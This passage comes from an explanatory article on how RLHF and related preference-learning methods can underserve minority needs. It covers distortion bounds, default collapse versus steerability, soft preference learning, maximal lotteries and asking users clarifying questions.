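The best default is to always mention the grant, which gives an average loss of 0.8 compared with a chatbot that knows each student's income. But 80% of the students' choices favor leaving the grant out. If the reference model mentions it half the time, the best model at λ = 0.1 mentions it in about one in a million replies. The average loss is then 2.0, all of it borne by low-income students.

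Always mentioning the grant is better than never mentioning it only if the information is worth more than 4 points to a low-income student. Students who always choose the reply they prefer would split 80–20 whether the information was worth 10 points or 0.1 points, so the company couldn't tell from their choices which default is better.

Hesitation adds little information here. Suppose each student follows a Bradley–Terry model with these values as scores. High-income students then choose the reply with the grant information 27% of the time and low-income students almost always, so that reply gets 41.5% of the choices. If the information were worth only 3 points to a low-income student, the reply would get 40.6%. The better default differs between the two cases, but the company would need thousands of choices to detect a gap of 0.9 percentage points, and would already have to know the values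 to interpret it.

A more representative pool of raters would only partly help. If 40% of the students had low incomes, always mentioning the grant would be worth 3.4 points on average, but if each student always chose the answer they preferred, they would still reject it 60 to 40.

A compromise, such as a single sentence about the grant, might do better. Suppose it lowers the answer's value by 0.1 points for high-income students and raises it by 8 points for low-income students, for a mean gain of 1.52. Students who act on even slight preferences would reject this sentence 80 to 20 as well. Hesitant students would choose it 58% of the time, because most high-income students hardly care either way. How badly RLHF treats a minority with a strong need therefore depends partly on how consistently the majority acts on small annoyances.

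### How much can people lose on average?

Voting theorists call the loss from relying on choices alone distortion. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply the idea to language models. They divide the average value of the best single model by the average value of the trained one, and take the worst case over all possible populations:

$$\text{distortion}=\max_{\text{populations}}\ \frac{\text{mean value of the best single model}}{\text{mean value of the trained model}}$$

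A single model here gives every user the same answer, or the same random mixture of answers. All values lie between 0 and 1. An answer with grant information might be worth 1 to a low-income student, and an answer without it might be worth 0.1 to a high-income student. Always mentioning the grant is then worth 0.20 on average, 2.5 times the 0.08 from never mentioning it.

How large the ratio can become depends on the steepness $\eta$, which sets how reliably a rater picks the answer they value more. The key quantity is

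$$D(\eta)=\frac{\eta/4}{\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12}=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

The numerator is the slope of the choice curve where a rater is undecided, and the denominator is the curve's average slope from there to the largest possible difference in value. $D(\eta)$ is above 1 because the curve flattens, so a small preference shifts the votes more per point of value than a large one does. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below $D(\eta)$ if each rater makes one comparison and there are many possible answers. They also prove that the Borda winner, which is the answer unconstrained RLHF produces, has a distortion of at most $D(\eta)^2$.

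| Steepness η | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for the Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The factor appears twice for the Borda winner because the proof compares both the winner and the best answer with a randomly drawn alternative, and each comparison can lose up to $D(\eta)$. The true worst case for Borda may be better than the value in the last column, since the proven lower limit at high $\eta$ is only about $\eta$.

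The unavoidable part of the loss comes from populations much like the Pell Grant's. Suppose $\eta=5$ and 2.5% of raters value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 97.5% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The few strong preferences exactly offset the many weak ones, so raters split 50–50 on every pair of answers. No method can find the special answer from these votes, although it is worth 2.5 times as much on average as any other.

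RLHF can do far worse when training limits how far the model can drift from its reference model. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with $\eta$. Their construction has three answers, and at $\eta=10$ it works with the following values.

| Answer | Value to 99.97% of raters | Value to the other 0.03% | Mean value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.0003 |
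| C | 1 | 0 | 0.9997 |

Suppose C turns up in the comparisons 20,000 times as often as A or B. The reward model then learns about A and B almost entirely from their comparisons with C. Both nearly always lose to C, but B wins 0.035% of the time and A only 0.027%, because the tiny minority strongly prefers B. The reward model therefore scores B above A, even though raters choose A over B 73% of the time in direct comparisons.

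The mistake causes harm only when the model can't simply give C. Suppose the reference model gives A and B about equally often and almost never gives C, and the drift limit is too tight to make C common but just loose enough to replace every A with a B. The RLHF-trained model then gives B nearly all the time, although A would be worth more than 300 times as much on average. Gölz and colleagues find that no value of $\eta$ guarantees any limit on the loss if developers correlate the two answers in each pair instead of drawing them independently.

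Raters' choices still contain enough information to avoid this failure. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning from human feedback never exceeds $D(\eta)$, with or without a drift limit. This method skips the single score and looks for a model whose answers win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other model within the limit.

### Is RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner"?

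In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply that the exponential loss isn't a basic property of RLHF. They attribute it to a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the reference model writes. In the example above, C dominates the comparisons but hardly ever appears in the reference model's output.

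Let $B$ be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the reference model's output. Over a representative range of penalty strengths, Oko and colleagues find that distortion grows in proportion to $\eta B$, apart from smaller factors. Because of the logarithm, $B$ can grow much more slowly than the ratio. If an answer is 10 times as common in the comparisons as in the model's output, $B$ must be at least 2.3, and if it is 1,000 times as common, at least 6.9. When the two frequencies match for every answer, distortion grows only in proportion to $\eta$, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. According to the lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, some loss is unavoidable when the frequencies don't match, but it stays relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

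The two results are compatible, and Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers. Gölz and colleagues had already written that their exponential bound depends on a mismatch, and they left open what happens without one. The newer analysis also assumes that developers clip the rewards (cut off scores beyond a set limit) and that each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model.

Real training comes close to meeting the matching condition when developers collect ratings of their own reference model's answers, but not when they reuse pairs written by other models. Such reuse is common. Olmo 3's developers, for example, took most of their pairs from Qwen models. A mismatch makes a large loss possible, but only under a very particular set of preferences, and the proofs don't show how often such preferences occur.

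### A good average can hide a bad deal

"Utilitarian" here means that only the average counts, and the ratio compares a model with the best single model. In that example, a chatbot that always mentions the Pell Grant would have a ratio of exactly 1, although it annoys four students in five. A model can also raise the average while making some groups worse off.

Brodkey and colleagues found this with real ratings of four coffees from the Great American Coffee Taste Test. They turned the ratings of 3,369 people into one simulated choice per person and used those choices to learn how often to serve each coffee. They looked at six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. For each group, they divided the value of the best fixed mix of coffees for that group by the value of the coffees its members got.

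In a parallel study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred style. The table gives the ratio for the worst-served group in each study.

| What people get | Coffee | Why is the sky blue? |
|---|---|---|
| One mix for everyone, from Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| One mix for everyone, from Brodkey and colleagues' method | 1.25 | 1.35 |
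| Every option equally often, with no learning | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| A mix that depends on a person's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |

With Nash learning, the worst-served group of coffee drinkers would have got 28% more value from its own best mix. Compared with serving the four coffees equally often, both methods that learned one mix for everyone raised the average value but lowered it for several groups, including the worst-served one.

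For the answers about the sky, by contrast, a single learned mix served the worst-off group much better than giving all six equally often, because two of the six were factually wrong and few personas liked them best. Learning from pooled choices seems to help everyone when it removes answers that are bad for everyone. When all the options are reasonable, as with the coffees, it can help one group and hurt another.

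These numbers don't measure RLHF, since neither single-mix method fits a reward model. Brodkey and colleagues deliberately included some groups whose tastes differ from the average, so the worst-served group isn't typical. Knowing a person's groups helps only if those groups are related to what that person wants. Brodkey and colleagues prove that the limit $D(\eta)$ applies again when they aren't.

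### Does it help to say more?

These losses arise when the model knows little or nothing about the asker, which a user can often change with a few words. Suppose that people who want photosynthesis explained say only whether they want a university-level answer. The model can then give the biochemical explanation to the 35 who do and the school-level one to the other 65. The mean rating rises from 4.4, for the best single answer, to 5.25, which is about two thirds of the way to the 5.7 it would reach if everyone got their favourite.

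But the asker has to know which fact matters. A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant has no reason to mention family income when asking how to choose a college, and will probably never find out what the chatbot left out unless it asks about income.

The model also has to act on what the user says. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training that makes a model's default answers one-sided ("default collapse") also makes it less reliable at leaving that default when users say what they want ("steerability loss"). A model could have default collapse without steerability loss if, for example, it suggested recipes with meat by default but switched as soon as a user mentioned being vegan.

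The researchers used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions that reflect opposite ends of one of six cultural-value dimensions, such as individualism against collectivism. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model toward each end, for a total of twelve runs per model. They kept all questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing.

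In the default test, the researchers asked the model a neutral question. In the steering test, they described one end of the dimension in the prompt and told the model to answer accordingly, even if it would otherwise recommend something else. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction for both ends. In a third test, which measured recognition, they asked which of the two actions expresses a given end, and the model again had to be right about both ends. The results below are for Llama 3.1, which the researchers trained by supervised fine-tuning.

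| Share of test questions | Before training | After one-sided training | After extra training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides when instructed | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The default moved first, with the models picking the trained side on nearly all test questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability had fallen to 27% after 48 training steps and was below 1% by step 1,314, when the models picked the trained side whichever side the prompt asked for. The same happened on questions about work and family, so the models had learned to favour a value rather than just memorising answers about particular topics. Dierking and colleagues also found both effects in GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4, and with DPO and RLHF.

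### Can't follow or won't follow?

A model that ignores an instruction may be unable to tell which answer the instruction calls for, or it may be able to tell and still not give it. In most cases where steering failed, recognition had failed too, which suggests the first explanation. The researchers then took the collapsed models and trained them further on recognition questions alone. Steerability returned to 95%, although this extra training included no steering prompts and left the default mostly one-sided. (To change the default itself, the paper proposes a different training objective, stance-distribution matching.)

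Still, the models probably hadn't lost their understanding of the other side. A model that always picks the trained option scores zero on both the steering and the recognition test, because passing either one requires picking each option once. As Dierking and colleagues acknowledge, the two kinds of prompt are also worded very similarly, so practice on one could transfer to the other. And a fairly small amount of further training restored the ability, which would be surprising if the models had lost the knowledge.

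Free-text answers support this reading. The researchers removed the two options, told the models to argue for the side opposite to their training, and had another language model score the answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully follows the instruction. The score fell from 6.28 before training to 4.89 at step 1,314 and ended at 5.12. The models still leaned the way the prompt asked, so the loss was much smaller than in multiple choice, where they followed almost no such instructions. The default answer also shifted strongly in free text, moving from 4.00 to 6.09 toward the trained side.

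The recovery also had more problems in free text. After recognition training, models followed both instructions slightly better than the original model had, but 13% of their answers were unusable. In one of the twelve runs, 79% were unusable.

A model can get better at telling two sides apart while becoming harder to steer towards either. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning on a second dataset, drawn from Pew surveys, with the majority views of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans as the two sides. On political questions, recognition rose from 13% to 33%, but steerability fell from 46% to 31%.

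### How hard and how long developers train

The DPO runs show most clearly that a model with a one-sided default can still be steerable. The default became almost completely one-sided at every penalty weight, but steerability stayed above 80% at λ = 2 and fell below 25% at λ = 0.05. A developer who wants a firm default can apparently keep most of the steerability by optimising less strongly.

For RLHF, the researchers also varied how much the ratings agreed. They gave each training question one preferred answer, then reversed the preference on a random 25% or 45% of the questions. At the weakest penalty, λ = 0.001, the share of default answers on the trained side was as follows.

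| Training questions that favour the trained side | Default answers on the trained side |
|---|---|
| 100% | 92% |
| 75% | 93% |
| 55% | 70% |

A three-to-one majority produced the same default as unanimity. The reward models had generalised the majority's view and scored its option higher at least 83% of the time, even on new questions. With a 55–45 split, the reward models gave the two options nearly equal scores, but strong optimisation still pushed the default well past 55%. The formula for the penalised optimum predicts this amplification, though the runs didn't reach the extremes it implies for a perfectly fitted reward model.

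The penalty's effect on steerability is less clear for RLHF. On multiple-choice questions, steerability fell faster with a weaker penalty. In free text, it fell with longer training, and models with a stronger penalty ended up less steerable (4.31 at λ = 0.1, compared with 5.38 at λ = 0.001). Part of this may be due to general damage to the model, since the penalty covered only the relative probability of the two options and did little to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour. At λ = 0.1, nearly a third of the free-text answers were unusable.

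### From the experiment to a chatbot

Dierking and colleagues say their set-up isn't meant to describe deployed models. Developers usually train a chatbot on many objectives, including following instructions, which should directly reward it for acting on what a user says. In this experiment, all or most training examples in each run rewarded one side, and none rewarded following a user's stated view. The researchers also ran each configuration only once, so it's unclear how much the results would vary by chance.

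The experiment is also about values, whereas a person with an unusual case more often needs the model to act on a fact, such as a low income or a university course. Dierking and colleagues cite some related evidence on released models. Sorensen and colleagues (2026) found instruction-tuned models less steerable than their base models across a broad set of tasks. Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied prompts that contradict what a model has memorised, and found that models relied on the prompt more at first during instruction tuning and then less. Longer instruction tuning may therefore make a model worse at adapting its answer to an unusual fact that a user states, even if the model follows most other instructions well.

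## What can be changed in the ratings, the training or the prompt?

Some of the remedies below make a model's answers more varied, and others give the model information about the user. With varied answers, some users still see the answer a minority prefers, which matters for public debate. But as the plain-to-technical example showed, varied answers can suit people less well on average than a good default. Only information about a particular user can make that user more likely to get the answer that suits them.

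### More than one comparison per rater

One comparison per rater isn't enough to tell whether a population is indifferent or deeply divided. Suppose raters choose between a plain and a technical explanation. The vote is 50–50 if nobody cares and everybody guesses, but also if half the raters choose the plain explanation 90% of the time and the other half choose the technical one 90% of the time.

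A second comparison, on another topic, separates the two cases. Indifferent raters pick the same kind of explanation twice 50% of the time, and divided raters do so 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). In general, if a rater with hidden context $z$ picks the technical explanation with probability $p_z$, the share of raters who pick it both times is

$$\mathbb{E}_z[p_z^2]=\big(\mathbb{E}_z[p_z]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}_z[p_z]$$

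Single comparisons give only the mean of $p_z$. Pairs of comparisons also give its variance, which measures how much raters differ.

Halpern and colleagues survey theoretical work showing that two comparisons per rater are enough, under mild conditions, to recover the whole mix of rater types in models where each rater values an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Developers could then aim for something other than the highest average, such as an answer that no group finds very bad. In a related model, asking raters to pick the best of three answers gives similar information. The time a rater takes to choose can also indicate how strong the preference is.

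Developers could record which comparisons came from the same person and use that record in training. This may need little extra labelling, because raters can each make many comparisons. About 20 crowdworkers supplied most of Anthropic's early ones.

Raters' choices still wouldn't show how much an answer matters to them, because a rater who always picks the answer they prefer would make the same choices if every answer mattered twice as much. The company in the Pell Grant example could discover that it has two groups of students, but it would still need a way to compare how much the grant information matters to each. It also wouldn't know which group a new student belongs to.

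### A reward model that reads the context

Context-aware preference modelling makes the missing facts an input. Pitis and colleagues split the reward model's task into working out the context and then judging the answers in that context. They show that the total error is at most the sum of the errors in the two steps. Let $\Delta_c$ be how much better one answer is than another in context $c$, let $p(c\mid x)$ be the chance of that context given the prompt, and let hats mark the model's estimates. Then

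$$\big|\Delta-\hat\Delta\big|\;\le\;\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,\big|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c\big|\;+\;\sum_c\big|\hat\Delta_c\big|\,\big|p(c\mid x)-\hat p(c\mid x)\big|$$

The bound comes from adding and subtracting $\sum_c p(c\mid x)\hat\Delta_c$ and applying the triangle inequality. The first sum is the error in judging answers when the context is known. The second is the error in guessing the context, which matters most where the context makes a big difference.

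In the photosynthesis example, the biochemical explanation is rated 1 point lower than the school-level one for a child, 2 points lower for an exam candidate and 3 points higher for a university student. With the true shares of 45%, 20% and 35%, its average rating is 0.2 points higher. A model that scores both explanations correctly for each kind of user but assumes shares of 60%, 20% and 20% rates it 0.4 points lower on average and picks the wrong default. The 0.6-point error comes entirely from the assumed shares. If the user mentions being at university, the model doesn't need to assume any shares.

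The approach only works if reward models use context. Pitis and colleagues found that existing models generally benefited from context but sometimes failed to take it fully into account. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on their pairs of examples in which changing the context reverses the preference. On the datasets they tested, the fine-tuned model used context better than GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, which is ten times its size. The pairs are synthetic, and the researchers chose cases that are easy to judge once the context is known, so real conversations are probably harder.

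Pitis and colleagues found that 16 to 32 of a person's choices were enough to infer a useful profile, which can apply to all of that person's prompts. An explicit criterion predicted preferences best, followed by a description of the specific situation and then a general profile. They suggest that developers spend some of their labelling budget on having people write down the context, instead of only having them rank answers to ambiguous prompts.

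Other fixes to the reward model don't supply this information. Distributional preference learning estimates how much raters disagree, but not which fact would resolve the disagreement. Reweighting near-duplicates only stops repeated answers from distorting the scores.

### Separate weights for variety and closeness

Soft preference learning, which Slocum and colleagues propose, splits the penalty for drift into its two parts and gives each its own weight:

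$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+\lambda_V\,H(\pi)+\lambda_R\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)]$$

$\lambda_V$ is the weight on variety, which the entropy $H$ measures, and $\lambda_R$ is the weight on closeness to the reference model. The best model is then

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\lambda_R/\lambda_V}\,e^{r(y)/\lambda_V}$$

If both weights equal λ, this is ordinary RLHF. Basic preference matching sets $\lambda_V=1$ and $\lambda_R=0$. This removes the reference model, so the odds between two answers are $e$ to the power of the difference in their scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these odds equal the odds in the raters' votes.

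The table applies the formula to three earlier examples. Raters split 60–40 in the first two columns, and in the last they like an answer less the further it is from their ideal.

| Objective | Majority's answer, even reference model | Majority's answer, if the reference model gives it 10% | Middle answer, 35–30–35 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF, λ = 0.1 | 98% | 86% | 99.5% |
| Soft preference learning, $\lambda_V$ = 0.2, $\lambda_R$ = 0.1 | 88% | 72% | 91% |
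| Preference matching | 60% | 60% | 48% |

Preference matching gives the middle answer 48% of the outputs, although only 30% of raters like it best. This happens because the method matches the shares implied by the reward model's scores, which can differ from the shares of raters who rank each answer first. Any averaging in the reward model therefore carries over to the outputs.

Dropping the reference model would also be risky for text, because there are far more bad texts than good ones. If a good answer scores 10 points more than each of 100,000 pieces of nonsense, matching still produces nonsense about 82% of the time. The method has a conditional version for text. In tests on OPT and Llama models, this version reportedly improved on standard RLHF by 29% to 41% on one measure of how well a model matches human preferences.

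Slocum and colleagues tested soft preference learning by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and collecting 100 very short stories about a doctor and a close relative. The version trained with DPO often reused the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. Raising its sampling temperature, which makes less likely words more common, made the stories more varied but also produced many strings that weren't words. Soft preference learning with $\lambda_V$ at twice $\lambda_R$ increased variety by a similar amount with much less damage to the text.

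The difference arises because a higher temperature flattens the distribution over each token separately, so small risks add up. If each token has a 1% chance of being a mistake, 63% of 100-token stories will contain at least one. Soft preference learning flattens the distribution over whole texts, so the best texts stay the most probable. It also helped with difficult mathematics problems when the model had many attempts, because the attempts varied more.

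Slocum and colleagues got the best results with settings between ordinary training and full proportionality. Quality fell when they pushed variety further, perhaps because some disagreement in the data is error. But a modest change in the weights does little to preserve minority preferences. With $\lambda_R$ = 0.1 and $\lambda_V$ = 0.2, an 80–20 split among raters still becomes 99.9% to 0.1% in the model's answers.

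### What if majorities go round in a circle?

Suppose 40% of raters rank descriptions of Paris in the order food, art, romance. Another 30% rank them romance, food, art, and the remaining 30% rank them art, romance, food. Each rater is consistent, but food beats art 70 to 30, art beats romance 70 to 30, and romance beats food 60 to 40. No set of scores can reproduce these votes, because scores always put the descriptions in a single order. A Bradley–Terry fit puts food slightly ahead. At λ = 0.05, with a reference model that produces all three equally often, 93% of the outputs would then be about food, although 60% of raters prefer romance to food.

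A maximal lottery avoids the arbitrary choice by picking a mixture of answers that no other answer or mixture beats on average. Let $M(y,y')$ be the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $y'$ minus the share who prefer $y'$ to $y$. The lottery $p^*$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^*}\big[M(y,y')\big]\ge 0\quad\text{for every answer } y'$$

For Paris, the lottery is 40% food, 20% art and 40% romance. Against a model that always writes about romance, food loses by a margin of 0.2 and art wins by 0.4. Food comes up twice as often as art, so the two cancel out and the lottery ties. It also ties with a model that always writes about food and with one that always writes about art.

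Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to a whole language model. It replaces the score with a model that predicts which of two answers raters would prefer. Halpern and colleagues explain that the language model then trains against its own outputs and moves toward a mix of answers that no rival can beat.

This produces variety only when majorities form a cycle. If one answer beats all the others, the lottery always picks it, even if the vote is 51–49. In the Pell Grant example, Nash learning would leave the grant out every time. A penalty for drifting from the reference model makes the result less one-sided only if the penalty is large. In a 60–40 split, switching from the minority's answer to the majority's raises the chance of winning by 0.1, whatever the opponent does. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer and the penalty weight is 0.01, the odds for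 the majority's answer are $e^{0.1/0.01}$, or about 22,000 to 1.

Exact copies of an answer don't affect a maximal lottery, which is an advantage over Borda scores. Near-copies still can, however close they are.

### Setting the mix of views directly

Stance-distribution matching lets developers choose how often each view should appear instead of deriving the mix from votes. Dierking and colleagues keep the ordinary RLHF objective and add a penalty, with weight $\mu$, for departing from a target distribution $q$ over stances. If $p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)$ is how often ordinary RLHF would give stance $s$, the best model gives it with probability

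$$p^*(s)\propto p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{\lambda/(\lambda+\mu)}\;q(s)^{\mu/(\lambda+\mu)}$$

Within each stance, the answers keep the same relative probabilities as under ordinary RLHF, so the model can still end up arguing each side in mostly one way.

The target has little effect unless its weight, $\mu$, is large. Suppose raters split 60–40 between two stances, the reference model and the target are both split 50–50, and λ is 0.01. Ordinary RLHF produces the majority's stance in practically all answers. With $\mu$ = 0.1 that share is still 98%, and with $\mu$ = 1 it is 60%.

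One language model identifies the prompts the target applies to, and another places each sampled answer on a scale from 1 to 7. Dierking and colleagues tried this in two runs with Llama 3 8B, each rewarding one side of one value and setting a target for another.

| | Rewarded side chosen by default | Divergence from the target on the other value |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for achievement, target for views on hierarchy | 43% to 97% | 0.58 to 0.24 |
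| Reward for enjoyment, target for views on individual and group | 82% to 91% | 1.12 to 0.67 |

(The percentages run from the first saved checkpoint to the last.)

Both runs moved toward the target while still raising the reward, but neither came very close. In the run that rewarded enjoyment, most of the improvement came from neutral answers falling from 24% to 14%, because the target included no neutral answers. Pushing a model toward two opposed camps can therefore remove the compromise answers that some people would want.

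The method also pools stances over all the relevant prompts, so a model could meet the target by always taking one side on holidays and the other on work. Someone asking about holidays might then never see the alternative. Dierking and colleagues leave open how to choose the target and whether the method preserves steerability.

### Keeping variety while the model learns to imitate

Olmo 3 had already lost much of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, before any change to the RLHF objective could take effect. Springer and colleagues therefore changed the earlier stages of training. In their method, annotation-anchored training, the model first learns from documents with short labels for things like topic, place and characters. During fine-tuning, it learns to write answers that fit their labels, but the loss excludes the labels themselves, so the model keeps the broad range it learned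 earlier. Given a prompt, the model generates labels first, then writes an answer to match.

On stories that began "Once upon a time", the method closed about 85% of the gap in variety between a 2.5-billion-parameter base model and its ordinary fine-tuned version. Average accuracy on a set of standard tests stayed within about a point and a half at every size. The gain depends on labelling the pretraining documents, so developers can't get the full benefit by applying the method to a finished model. Springer and colleagues tested it only on models of up to 2.5 billion parameters and only with supervised fine-tuning. Later preference training could narrow the answers again.

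### When should everyone get the same answer?

For some prompts, more variety would mean more mistakes. A parent who asks what dose of medicine to give a child needs the correct number every time. Strong optimisation helps here because it removes uncommon mistakes as well as answers that suit minority tastes.

Consistency is useful even when several answers are equally good. If three colleagues ask how to write dates in a shared spreadsheet, any standard format will do, but giving each of them a different one will cause trouble.

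A stable default also gives people something predictable to correct. Dierking and colleagues consider a narrow default a useful fallback when context is missing, as long as users can override it. Their DPO runs with a strong penalty suggest that users can.

Developers can't tell from vote shares alone what should vary, so they need to decide this themselves, sometimes for different parts of a single answer. An explanation of photosynthesis can vary in length, tone and level, but the chemical equation should stay the same.

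### Asking for several answers

Users can get more variety from a finished model by asking for several answers at once with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee, as *Verbalized Sampling* proposes. The paper argues that training has concentrated the model on the most typical response to each kind of request, which is a particular joke when the user asks for just one. When the user asks for a set of jokes with probabilities, the most typical response should be a set that resembles the range the model learned from its original training text. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking directly. It recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity, and more capable models gained more.

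*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the probabilities add anything to a plain list. The instruction was either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions. The score is the total quality of all the distinct answers divided by the highest possible total. The table gives the scores after 50 answers.

| Instruction | Llama 8B, short factual lists | GPT-4o, short factual lists | Llama 8B, open-ended | GPT-4o, open-ended |
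|---|---|---|---|---|
| List, in the user's message | 88.6% | 89.8% | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| List with probabilities, in the user's message | 89.8% | 84.3% | 9.2% | 8.7% |
| List, in the system prompt | 72.0% | 68.1% | 8.9% | 7.3% |
| List with probabilities, in the system prompt | 79.2% | 68.6% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

(The open-ended scores are low because full marks would take 200 different good answers.)

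A plain request for a list in the user's message did about as well as any version with probabilities, and clearly better with GPT-4o. Probabilities helped a little when both instructions were in the system prompt, as in the original method. The wording and placement of the instruction therefore seem to matter more than the probabilities. But the comparison covers only two older models, and probabilities may help stronger ones more.

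Asking a model to list many answers, instead of giving one at a time, increases variety but lowers average quality. In a test on open-ended prompts from real chats, Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers per prompt. When the models gave one answer at a time, an average of 13.7 answers were distinct, with a mean quality of 4.9 out of 10. When the models listed as many as they could, 27.8 were distinct, but mean quality fell to 3.7. Answers further down a list tended to be worse. A reward model graded the quality, so some of the drop could be due to it scoring conventional answers higher.

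Different models can also contribute different answers. Liu and colleagues trained a program to pick the most suitable of 18 models for each prompt. It scored 26.3%, compared with 23.8% for the best single model. Picking the best model for every prompt would have scored 33.0%.

Lists don't fully undo the effects of training, though. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several stories in one conversation raised variety but didn't close the gap between instruction-tuned models and their base models.

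Unlike variety spread over many users, a list of answers lets each person choose. This works well for names or gift ideas, which take seconds to compare. It can also help people who don't know what to ask for. A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant might notice it in a list of ways to pay for college. But few people want to read three full explanations of photosynthesis to find the one at their level, and choosing between two medical answers may take knowledge the reader lacks.

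### Asking the user

The model can ask a clarifying question to get the missing information. This is worthwhile when the expected improvement in the answer outweighs the annoyance of the interruption. In the photosynthesis example, knowing whether the reader wants a university-level explanation raises the mean rating by 0.85 points, so asking is worthwhile if the interruption lowers the rating by less than that. If the prompt already mentions a seven-year-old, the question interrupts the user without improving the answer.

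Training a model to ask good questions is difficult because training on an average score can make the questions uniform too. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to ask simulated users about their preferences. The reward came only at the end of the conversation and depended on how well the final answer suited the user. In one medical example, the model asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, about hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention. None of the three matched any of the users' preferences. On mathematics problems, it asked every user the same sequence of questions, whatever they replied.

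Bose and colleagues' own method learns beforehand, from complete profiles of many users, which preferences tend to go together. It then keeps a running estimate of what kind of user it is dealing with and updates the estimate by Bayes' rule:

$$P(z\mid \text{all replies so far})\propto P(\text{latest reply}\mid z)\;P(z\mid \text{earlier replies})$$

Here $z$ stands for the kind of user. Suppose half of users are casual readers and half are formal ones, and that 90% of casual readers but only 10% of formal ones want a conversational tone. A user who doesn't want that tone is 90% likely to be formal. If 80% of formal readers and 10% of casual ones want precise definitions, the chance that this user wants them rises from 45% to 73%, even though the user was never asked about definitions. The method picks the questions that should reduce its uncertainty most, then passes its final guess about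 all the preferences to the model that writes the answer.

The researchers tested this on four kinds of problem, with five questions per user. On their scale, 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social situations | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a model to ask questions | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
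| Reinforcement learning | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| Average preferences, no questions | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| Bayesian method | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

The Bayesian method averaged 80.8, compared with 68.5 for reinforcement learning. When two users gave different replies to the same question, the Bayesian method asked them different next questions 39% to 62% of the time, compared with at most 28% for the reinforcement-learning model. Most of the improvement came from knowing which preferences go together. Even with random questions, the method closed 21% of the gap between using average preferences and having full knowledge, and well-chosen questions raised that to 24%.

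Writing for the average user without asking any questions beat reinforcement learning on three of the four kinds of problem, and asking five good questions improved on it by only four to six points. This supports using a sensible default, at least for readers who want quick help. But the scores are averages over users, so they could hide large gains for the few with unusual preferences.

The users were also simulated. They replied consistently and chose from a fixed set of preferences, while real people are often unsure what they want. Bose and colleagues warn that the correlations a system learns from a population may carry social biases. A user who gives one reply typical of a group could then get answers based on a stereotype of that group.

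Ordinary preference training may even discourage models from asking questions, as the judge's scores in *Diverging Preferences* suggested. Bose and colleagues also cite a study of leading models in which 29% of attempts to learn a user's preferences led to worse answers than a generic reply.

A stored profile of the user could reduce the number of questions a chatbot needs to ask, but Halpern and colleagues note that close personalisation may narrow what people see and reinforce what they already believe. Preferences also change with the task. The same person may want a rigorous derivation in mathematics and an intuitive explanation in biology, so even a chatbot with a detailed profile will sometimes have to ask which kind of answer the user wants.
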